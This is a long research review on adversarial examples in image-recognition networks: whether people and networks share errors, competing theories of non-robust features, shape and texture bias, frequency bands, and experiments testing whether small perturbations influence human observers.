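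Klein and colleagues found that hurrying people did not make their answers more like those of networks. They were testing whether networks reach human-like accuracy but make different errors because they are good models of only the first moments of human vision, before memory or further thought changes people's answers. Participants saw noisy or blurred pictures for between 8 and 267 milliseconds, each followed by a mask, and had 800 milliseconds to tap one of eight categories. (For the two longest viewing times, the researchers also ran a version with a longer deadline.) Consistency between people and the ten networks rose with viewing time and never exceeded about 0.4. People already agreed more with one another than with the networks after only 17 milliseconds.

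Klein and colleagues found that more accurate networks were more consistent with people, but beyond that they found no reliable effect of a network's size, design or training data. Some of the apparent progress since 2020 may therefore reflect better accuracy, which raises the highest kappa a network can reach. Kappa also depends on the images. Two of their networks had an error consistency of 0.67 on clear photographs that neither had seen in training, and 0.0 on photographs from the ImageNet training set. Because each kappa value describes a pair of observers on a particular set of images, comparing values across studies is risky.

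### When both are wrong, do they give the same wrong answer?

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, come closest to measuring shared confusions without an attack. They reanalysed the 2021 human data and added a second measure, misclassification agreement, which uses the images that two observers both get wrong and rises when they choose the same wrong label more often. They also sorted 65 combinations of distortion type and strength by how much each lowered human accuracy. Their model comparison left out the combinations that reduced people to guessing.

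Under moderate distortion, people often made the same wrong choice as one another, and several models came close to that level of agreement. Xu and colleagues attribute this to "false leads", distortions that hide the true class while suggesting a specific alternative. Some false leads misled both people and models. Under stronger distortion, people agreed less often on the wrong answer, both with one another and with the models.

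The two measures can give different results. When contrast was very low, people agreed closely on which images they could recognise but hardly at all on what the others showed, so error consistency alone would have made their behaviour look uniform.

The most human-like models varied with the difficulty of the images. Models trained on pictures paired with text matched people well at every level. Convolutional networks matched people better than vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another) under moderate distortion, but worse under strong distortion. When Xu and colleagues combined the two measures, no model approached the agreement between people. People and networks therefore share some confusions on distorted photographs, but people share more of them with each other than with any network.

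*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (Kul and Wills, 2026) seems at first to conflict with this evidence. The study used photographs from ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places. In the largest experiment, 398 people saw 270 pictures for 50 milliseconds each and chose among nine categories. CoCa, a model trained on images and text, agreed with people more than people agreed with one another.

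The kappa in this study, however, compares the labels that observers gave, so it counts shared correct answers as agreement and largely measures accuracy. In the study's first experiment, which had ten equally common categories, people were right 86% of the time after a 50-millisecond view, and the kappa between them was 0.79. Two observers with that accuracy and unrelated errors would score about 0.71. CoCa was right 92% of the time in the largest experiment, against 86% for people, so it would have had an advantage on this measure even if none of its errors resembled theirs.

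Kul and Wills caution against treating the agreement as evidence that people and models make similar errors. When both misclassified the same picture, they often gave different wrong answers, especially in an experiment where people could type any word and models had to pick from 1,000 labels. The different response formats would have produced some of that disagreement. With a short list of options, people and models made too few errors for a useful comparison of their confusion matrices.

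### Images selected because models fail on them

Researchers can also collect unaltered photographs that a model misclassifies. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 such photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. They call them "natural adversarial examples". DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, classified only about 2% of them correctly.

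Scores on such a collection are subject to a selection effect. Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher keeps the 100 that model A got wrong. Model A scores zero on those 100 by construction. Model B would still score about 90% if its errors were unrelated to A's, so a score of 40% would show that the two models share many errors. Likewise, ResNet-50's failure on ImageNet-A only reflects how the images were selected, but DenseNet-121's failure is evidence that networks share errors.

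The same problem is worse for adversarial perturbations, because the attacker optimises each one against a particular network. Researchers can find out whether other observers share the confusion only by testing them.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) presented an early set of hard cases for models that give written answers to questions about pictures. The questions came in pairs, and a model earned credit only for getting both right, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%.

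The best current models do far better on questions of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a stricter score requires a model to answer all four correctly on each of four tries. A single mistake in 16 answers counts as failure, so even a low error rate lowers this score noticeably. The top five averaged 86% on it. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter score, while Claude Opus 5.5, ranked twelfth, went from 91.2% to 63.0%.

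Question selection affected both the model and human results. The team kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and applied a similar filter to the variants. This filter is much milder than the one behind ImageNet-A, because a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in four independent tries. Sixteen of the 18 tested models also came out after the team had finished collecting questions. The team also required that at least three of four people had solved each original question. That step and a later quality check raised individual human accuracy from 80.3% on the candidates to 90.8% on the remaining questions.

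The best models outscored individual people on a single try. The study has no human figure comparable to the 86%, because each person answered only the original question in any group, and only once. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get all four variants right about 68% of the time, so perfect consistency may be a demanding standard for people too.

An AI model sorted the wrong answers from all 18 models by cause and attributed 73% of them to errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and arithmetic.

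People and models struggled with different kinds of questions. People did best on the visual questions, with 84% correct, and worst on mathematics and rule-following, with 76%. Models showed the reverse order, with 83% on the visual questions and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. The human figures cover all the candidate questions, while the model figures cover only those that survived selection, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Selection may have affected the order too, because a mathematics question that a strong model gets wrong may be unusually laborious for a person.

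The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. Kelly and colleagues don't compare people's wrong answers with the models', so their results are evidence about which questions are difficult, but not about whether people and models make the same confusions.

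*HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids part of the problem of selecting questions that models have already failed. It argues that a test of human-level perception should establish, without reference to how models perform, whether people can solve a question, and it presents 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people. Current models still showed consistent weaknesses on them, so that selection cannot be the only reason models struggle with pictures that people find easy.

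## Explanations of the features that perturbations change

Different networks seem to share some of the patterns that attacks disrupt, but researchers disagree about what those patterns are. They may be real regularities in photographs, small pieces of things that people recognise, or by-products of the way networks process images. It is also possible that attacks need no special pattern, because any imperfect classifier makes errors on images close to those it gets right. Each explanation leads to different expectations about how a perturbation should affect people.

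### Patterns that are useful but easy to reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that perturbations change patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so the network uses any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it. Training does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

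They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. For simplicity, they take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means that the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the link survives the worst change that the attacker may make:

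E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can use a perturbation in S to remove or reverse the feature's correlation with the label.

Two features can be equally useful but differ greatly in robustness. Suppose a coarse pattern averages +1 in pictures of trucks and −1 in pictures of cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A fine pattern averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two patterns separate the classes equally well, and each has a usefulness of about 0.71 after scaling. If an attacker can shift each pattern by 0.1, the coarse pattern's usefulness falls only to 0.64, but the fine pattern's falls to −0.71, which means it now indicates the wrong class as reliably as it indicated the right one before the attack.

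A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on both the coarse and the fine pattern. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a similar case where each class follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If the patterns vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 for the coarse pattern and 20 for the fine one. A typical truck then scores 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2, where any positive score means truck. Shifting both patterns by 0.1 toward cat lowers the score to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which changes the label to cat even though the coarse pattern has hardly changed. Adversarial training treats the fine pattern as more variable than it is, which reduces its weight and can lower accuracy somewhat.

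Jetley and colleagues had seen something similar in a real network a year earlier. Adding or subtracting a single pattern, which looked to a person like stray gashes and nothing like a frog, changed the network's label for a picture of a bird to frog. The pattern affected the frog score in much the same way on other pictures.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain real information about the target class. They chose a target class for each training image and applied a small targeted attack until a standard network gave the image that label. They then relabelled the image as the target class, so a picture of a cat perturbed toward truck became a training example of a truck. They trained a new network on these examples and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

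In one version, they picked each image's target class at random. In the other, they assigned one target class to each original class, so all cats, for example, received the same wrong label. They used CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
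| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the reduced ImageNet. The new networks did far better, although nearly every label they trained on would look wrong to a person.

A new network can learn from the labels because they match the perturbations. In the random version, the images labelled truck show cats, frogs, ships and everything else, so the visible objects give no clue to the label. But the images all contain the change that raised the first network's truck score, and a new network can learn to answer "truck" whenever it detects that change. This will help it recognise photographs of real trucks only if they contain the same pattern. If the attack had exploited only a quirk of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing about trucks.

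The fixed version is a stricter test. If every cat is labeled "deer" during training, a cat's visible shape predicts that label perfectly, and a network that relied on shape would call every real cat a deer. The visible objects therefore push accuracy below chance, and the patterns in the perturbations have to overcome that effect. The fixed version also addresses an objection to the version with random targets, that the attack may add faint traces of the target class's robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets.

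The same account explains transfer if networks learn similar non-robust features from similar photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images and found that the designs that learned most from them were also the ones the original perturbations fooled most often.

Ilyas and colleagues call the features incomprehensible to humans, but none of these experiments tested whether people respond to them weakly.

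### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool a network without containing anything another network can use. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane might make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and other networks may respond to the blue as well. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten additional networks and had the attack minimise

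L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the attacked network f toward the target class t, and the second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ predicting the true class y. The resulting perturbations also failed to fool networks that were not used to create them.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, giving each image the label of the next class in the list, so cats were labelled "deer". The figures below are for a budget of 8. "Shifted labels" means counting "deer" as the right answer for an ordinary cat image.

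| Result | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfers to a new network, with the same target | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

After training on Nakkiran's images, the new network classified most real cats as deer. It had learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels, because the perturbations contained nothing it could learn from.

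Nakkiran used an artificial task to show that adversarial examples can arise without non-robust features in the data. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and one in ten had the wrong label. A simple rule based on brightness could withstand very large perturbations. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, tiny perturbations changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

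In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples do not come from useful features and said they had never claimed otherwise. They pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, because the perturbations do not transfer between models and a model trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images.

Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition is too permissive. Under it, any robust feature becomes non-robust if one adds a quantity that is zero on every real photograph but that an attacker can change. The new feature predicts the label exactly as well as before, and the added quantity has nothing to do with the class. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such constructions, but their experiment gives them a better argument. If ordinary attacks worked only through additions of this kind, new networks trained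 on the relabelled images could not have learned to classify real photographs.

How much the useless part matters depends on the attack. Ilyas and colleagues report that their networks learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. In Nakkiran's test of an ordinary attack with a budget of 8, the visible objects had more influence, as the 40.4% for shifted labels shows. When the budget limited straight-line distance instead, the perturbations had more influence, with 33.2% for true labels and 27.3% for shifted ones.

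### Do the patterns help other kinds of training?

The relabelling experiment used supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn from images without labels. They argue that a truly useful feature, like the ones people rely on, should help under many kinds of training.

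The researchers used three methods besides supervised training. Contrastive learning teaches a network to represent altered copies of the same picture in similar ways. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representation and measured the classifier's accuracy.

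Their images came from a different procedure than the relabelled ones. The procedure starts with an unrelated picture and adjusts its pixels until a network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it does to a chosen training image, then gives the result that image's label. Using a standard network produces images whose useful features should be mostly non-robust, while using a robust network produces images with mostly robust features.

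Li and colleagues divided the accuracy from each set by the accuracy from ordinary images, then took the lowest result among the four training methods. On CIFAR-10, this gave 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. With supervised training alone, non-robust features still scored 0.645 on Tiny ImageNet, so they were useful for supervised classification, as Ilyas and colleagues had proposed. Attacks likewise transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways.

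Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their results also cast doubt on the result of a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training on the images with robust features had produced a fairly robust network. In one comparison, such a network kept only about 12% accuracy under a stronger attack with a budget of 4.

The main result of the relabelling experiment holds despite this criticism, because ordinary attacks do change patterns that help supervised networks classify real photographs. Nakkiran's result also holds, since a network can have weaknesses that no other network shares. The broader claim, that non-robust features belong to the photographs themselves and any good learner would find them, now looks doubtful. This doubt is relevant to human perception because people don't learn to see from a million labelled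 pictures. But contrastive learning and diffusion models are not models of human vision either, so a pattern that is useless to them could still affect people slightly.

### Small pieces of patterns that people recognise

A perturbation may look meaningless because it changes only small pieces of a meaningful pattern. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that a network might recognise dogs partly by the texture of the nose, or cats by their whiskers. Such details predict the class well, and a small perturbation can imitate or erase them. People would not recognise the altered detail on its own, even though it is part of a shape they know. On this view, robust and non-robust features are entangled, and some non-robust features are not just statistical accidents of the dataset.

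To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on images relabelled so that only non-robust features should be useful. They then tested the networks on images created with the help of a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | Nine-group ImageNet (chance 11%) |
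|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 21–23% | 24–31% |
| Fixed targets | 11–14% | 22–24% |

The ranges cover test images made with networks of different robustness. When the targets are fixed, robust features count against the correct answer, so Springer and colleagues treat those scores as a lower limit on the effect of entanglement. The limit is barely above chance on CIFAR-10 and about twice chance on ImageNet.

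The experiment relies on being able to adjust the features a robust network uses in the test images without changing any others. If some non-robust features also changed, the networks could have used those, and the scores would overstate the entanglement.

Tests of whether attacks transfer between networks give some independent support. Springer and colleagues found that targeted perturbations computed on a standard network rarely made networks of other designs choose the target. Perturbations from a slightly robust network transferred far better, but making the network much more robust reduced the benefit. They infer that different networks are more likely to share robust features than the particular details each one learns. If those shared features are also closer to the ones people use, perturbations from slightly robust networks should also influence people more.

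### Artefacts, or regularities that people miss

A pattern can predict something accurately without being a property of the thing it predicts. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has treated patterns as either signal or noise and has neglected artefacts, patterns that the method of observation introduces. For example, a viewer can tell where the light source is from a lens flare in a photograph, but the flare comes from light passing through that particular lens, and someone standing in the scene would not see it.

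Non-robust features could be artefacts in the same sense, produced by the interaction between photographs and the networks that process them. The relabelling experiment can't rule this out, because two networks that process images in similar ways should produce similar artefacts, and those artefacts could predict the label for both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a possible mechanism inside the network. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

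Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to most people. Those contrasts are real and affect how birds choose mates. Networks might likewise detect real differences between cats and trucks that human eyes or brains miss. Whether to call something an artefact also depends on the purpose of the observation. For example, a film director who adds lens flares deliberately would not consider them artefacts.

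Buckner proposes two ways to tell artefacts from real regularities. One is to look for the same feature with many methods, because an artefact of one method should disappear under others. The other is to intervene on the feature and see whether anything in the world changes. Li and colleagues' later results amount to a test of the first kind, and they suggest that the features are artefacts, at least those extracted from supervised networks. The test isn't conclusive, because a method may also fail to detect a real regularity.

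If a perturbation has no effect on human observers, the network may have responded to an artefact or to a real regularity that people don't perceive. Experiments on people can't easily distinguish the two. A consistent human bias toward the attack's target would be more informative, because an artefact that arises only in artificial networks would not easily explain it.

### Errors close to any imperfect classifier

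Small perturbations may also be a consequence of ordinary mistakes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the fact that networks misclassify some images with random noise. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines the straight-line distance d from the clean image to the nearest error:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

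Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. In an image with 3,072 colour values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of which don't affect the answer, whereas an attack moves the image straight toward the boundary.

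Ford and colleagues found that real networks come close to this formula on clean photographs, so adversarial examples are about as close to the photographs as one would expect from the networks' errors in noise. For noisy images, a theorem shows that if any classifier has an error rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

They tested only networks, but the theorem doesn't depend on how the classifier works. People also make mistakes on noisy images, so many of those images should be close to ones a person would get wrong, at least if each person would always give the same answer to the same image. But the distance within which the theorem guarantees an error grows in proportion to the noise, and people tolerate much more noise than older networks did. If a person reaches a given error rate only with five times as much noise as a network,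 the theorem allows that person's errors to be five times as far away.

The theorem also doesn't specify which wrong class is nearby. Close to the same noisy image of a cat, a person could mistake one image for a dog and a network could mistake another for a truck, so nearby errors don't imply that people and networks share confusions.

### Texture and shape

Cue conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Adults choose the shape about 96% to 99% of the time. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 76 networks, most of which chose the shape for only 10% to 20% of the images. Vision transformers and networks with very large training sets chose it more often. A small perturbation can alter a fine texture more easily than an object's outline, so a reliance on texture would help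 to explain why an attack can change a network's answer without changing a person's.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tried to teach networks to use shape by imitating the way children's vision matures. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to set the sharpness, contrast and colour of the training images. The first images were blurred and nearly colourless, with the weakest contrasts missing, and they gradually improved during training. All tests used normal, sharp images.

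A standard ResNet-50 network trained on 1.5 million images had a shape bias of 0.34, meaning it favoured shape over texture in 34% of its choices between the two. The version that favoured shape most strongly reached 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old child. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary images (65.0% against 63.0%).

Contrast mattered more than blur. In a separate comparison, networks trained with only the development of contrast sensitivity reached 0.73, while those trained with only the development of sharpness reached 0.41. Weak contrasts carry much of the texture in a picture, and removing them leaves mainly the large outlines. The network also relied less on shape when Lu and colleagues shuffled the training stages.

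The training also made attacks less effective. Under the strongest PGD attack tested, accuracy rose from 11% for the standard network to 39% for a version that balanced shape bias against accuracy. Adversarially trained networks did well against this type of attack but less well against some kinds of random noise. Relying more on shape therefore seems to make networks less vulnerable to attacks, though the attack still succeeded on most images. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the perturbations that still fooled the network influence people.

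A high score on cue conflict images doesn't prove that a network recognises whole shapes. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in which the parts of a scene form the outline of an unrelated object. A network trained on pictures with altered textures, which scores well on cue conflict images, identified only 14% of the hidden shapes. The network with the strongest developmental training identified 36%. Several large general-purpose models did worse than this second network, including GPT-4o at 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21%.

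### The width of the frequency band

People and networks also differ in the spatial frequencies they use, meaning how fine or coarse the patterns are. Spatial frequency is measured in cycles per image, where one cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so a band from 28 to 56 cycles per image is one octave wide, and one from 7 to 112 is four.

Subramanian and colleagues measured the band by adding noise at one range of frequencies at a time. If noise in one range makes recognition much harder, the observer must depend on that range. In their experiment, 14 people sorted 1,100 low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories with no time limit. The noise came in seven frequency ranges and several strengths. For each range, they found the strength that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results.

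The human band was 1.0 octave wide, similar to the band that earlier studies had found for letters and simple striped patterns. Every network's band was wider, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for a robust version of ResNet-50. Noise at frequencies well above or below the human band can therefore disrupt a network while having little effect on people, and a perturbation at those frequencies should do the same. But the bands overlap, so a perturbation within the human band could affect both people and networks.

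Networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias. Band width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks. Adding the band's centre frequency and the network's peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%.

In Subramanian and colleagues' series of otherwise identical networks, stronger adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but widened the band, taking it further from the human one. This is evidence against their suggestion that narrowing the band might make networks more robust. It also shows that making a network more resistant to attack can make it less similar to human vision.

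### Predictions for human observers

Each account implies a prediction about how a perturbation affects people, though most of these papers don't state one explicitly. Existing human tests have had mixed results. Veerabadran and colleagues found that subtle perturbations influence people as well as networks, while *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people seldom chose the networks' label even when several networks agreed on it. The table gives the result that would best fit each account.

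| Account | Expected effect on people | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive patterns in photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues propose | No effect if people can't detect the patterns; otherwise, a bias only when several networks are fooled | Perturbations that change widely learned patterns should also transfer between networks |
| Quirks of a single network, as in the examples by Nakkiran | No effect | The perturbation contains nothing typical of the target class |
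| Shortcuts tied to one kind of training, as Li and colleagues propose | No effect, even when several supervised networks are fooled | People learn to see in a different way |
| Pieces of recognisable patterns, as Springer and colleagues propose | A weak bias toward the target class | The perturbation adds details that belong to the target class |
| Artefacts of network processing, one possibility that Buckner raises | No effect | The pattern arises only inside artificial networks |
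| Real regularities that people miss, the other possibility that Buckner raises | No effect | Human vision doesn't register the pattern |
| Ordinary errors near most noisy images, as Ford and colleagues propose | No particular bias toward the target class | People have nearby errors too, but perhaps toward other classes |
| Greater reliance on texture, as Lu and colleagues measured | A weak bias at most, and a stronger one if the attacked network relies on shape | People give texture little weight |
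| A wider frequency band, as Subramanian and colleagues measured | No effect outside the human band; possibly a weak bias within it | People and networks share only part of the range |

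## Small perturbations shown to human observers

Two studies used ordinary photographs to test the predictions in the previous section. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed people perturbed pictures for a fraction of a second. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to compare two perturbed copies of the same picture. All seven researchers behind the earlier paper also worked on the later one, so the results don't come from independent teams.

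### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues needed perturbations that would transfer from networks to people, because nobody can read the parameters of the human visual system. A perturbation that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another, so they attacked ten ImageNet networks of six designs together. The attack raised the average log probability that the networks gave the target class, and a single network with a very low probability for the target could hold that average down. For the main test, they kept a picture only if all ten networks gave it the target label.

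Few people can name all the dog breeds among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers therefore merged the relevant classes into six familiar ones and paired them as cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. Each session used one pair, and the attack pushed each picture toward the other class in its pair.

A "retinal" layer in front of each network also made its input more like the eye's. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so someone looking at the middle of a picture would miss a perturbation that depends on fine detail near the edge. The layer blurred the picture increasingly with distance from the centre, based on measurements from macaques and the viewer's distance from the screen. Five of the ten networks had also been trained with this layer. Because the gradient passed through the blur, the attack gained nothing from detail that the blur removed.

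The 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at a cross at its center. A picture about 15 cm wide then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The short exposure made people make mistakes even on clean pictures, so a weak influence could change some answers. It also left little time for feedback between brain areas, a kind of processing that standard networks lack.

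The perturbation budget was 32, large enough for people to notice the perturbation on the screen. The researchers removed pictures with large green lawns because nearly all of them showed dogs, so colour could have revealed the answer. To check transfer, they tested the perturbed pictures on two networks that the attack had not used. These networks gave the target label 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the network and the class pair.

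### Flipped perturbations and questions with no right answer

People may make more errors on perturbed pictures simply because noise makes pictures harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also added an upside-down copy of each perturbation to the same photograph. The flipped copy has the same strength and texture, but its light and dark patches no longer line up with the object. It changed the two test networks' answers on at most 1.5% of pictures.

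People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes. Many participants worked on more than one class pair, which gave 91 individual comparisons. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them.

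Masking could explain this difference, although noise in general can't. An attack on a cat picture concentrates on whatever identifies the cat, perhaps the ears and muzzle. The upright perturbation may hide those parts, while the flipped one falls elsewhere. Observers have only two buttons, so anyone who fails to recognise the cat and guesses wrong answers "dog", and poor visibility would look like a bias toward the target.

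Another condition dealt with this problem by leaving out the right answer. Participants might see an airplane perturbed toward cat or toward dog, and had to press either "cat" or "dog". Hiding parts of the airplane doesn't make it look more like one animal than the other. Half the pictures were perturbed toward each class, so a habit of pressing "dog" would cancel out. The researchers raised the perturbation budget to 40 for this condition and kept only pictures that fooled at least seven of the ten networks.

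People chose the target significantly more than half the time for all three class pairs. The bias toward the target was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were more confident when the perturbation had influenced them. This condition is the study's best evidence for a shared confusion, because it measures the direction of people's errors as well as their number.

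The main condition is harder to interpret, and a later control added to the difficulty. Veerabadran and colleagues showed the cat and dog pictures to 50 people online with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may therefore come from perturbations obscuring useful parts of the picture. A bias toward the target class that persists without a time limit would also produce this result, and a task with only two possible answers can't separate the two explanations.

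Wichmann and Geirhos object that the 2018 study examined recognition under extreme conditions. People classified the pictures correctly only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pictures covered 14 degrees of the visual field, far more than the central two degrees or so where vision is sharpest. People always chose between two related classes, such as cat and dog. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these conditions sensible for detecting a small effect, but they don't think the result is very informative about how people normally recognise objects.

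The first experiment in the 2023 paper uses the same data as the 2018 paper, as its data statement confirms, so the result counts only once. Both papers report 38 participants, with 35 for cats and dogs, 24 for spiders and snakes, and 32 for vegetables. The new evidence begins with Experiment 2.

### "Which image looks more cat-like?"

In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues used the paired comparison described in the first section. Participants looked at two perturbed copies of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a named class.

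Each experiment had nearly 400 online participants, about 100 for each class or pair of classes. Each participant completed 96 test trials and eight checks with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat. If someone failed one check (or two in Experiment 4), the session ended early and the researchers discarded that person's data.

The attack used six networks and perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. People at home view their screens from different distances and angles, so the attack also rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at random at every step to find perturbations that worked from many views. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the retinal blur was important for influencing people, but adding it made no reliable difference in the later work.

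Each experiment paired the copies differently and left a different alternative explanation open:

| Experiment | The two copies | What else could explain the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat photo made more cat-like, and the same photo made less cat-like | One copy may simply look sharper |
| 3 | A photo of something else perturbed toward cat, and the same photo with that perturbation mirrored | One copy may look more distorted |
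| 4 | A photo of something else perturbed toward cat, and the same photo perturbed toward truck | People may interpret an odd question in different ways |

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural one, since people can sensibly judge which of two cat pictures looks more like a cat. But a perturbation may lower a network's cat score by blurring the cat, and people would then prefer the other copy because it is less blurred, which has little to do with shared confusions.

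In Experiment 3, both copies contain the same perturbation, mirrored left to right in one of them. This is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph are usually more alike than the top and bottom. A perturbation can still be easier to see in its original position. In a separate test, people judged the targeted copies to be more distorted than the mirrored ones, but perceived distortion didn't account for their choices in Experiment 3.

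Experiment 4 makes this explanation unlikely without a separate test. Participants judged the same pairs of pictures in different blocks of trials, answering "Which looks more cat-like?" in some and "Which looks more truck-like?" in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted copy would pick the same one both times, agreeing with the attack on one question but not the other, and would score 50% overall. To score higher, a person's choice has to depend on the class named in the question.

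In Experiment 4, neither copy looks like a cat or a truck, so people may not know what to look for. This weakness is less serious than the other two because it should mostly add random variation and pull the result toward 50%. It also can't explain the result of Experiment 2, where the question made sense.

People chose the targeted copy more often than chance in every experiment and for every class or pair of classes tested. Averaged over the four budgets, the rate was 3 to 5 percentage points above 50% in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points above in each of the other two experiments. The bias grew with the budget but was already reliable at a budget of 2.

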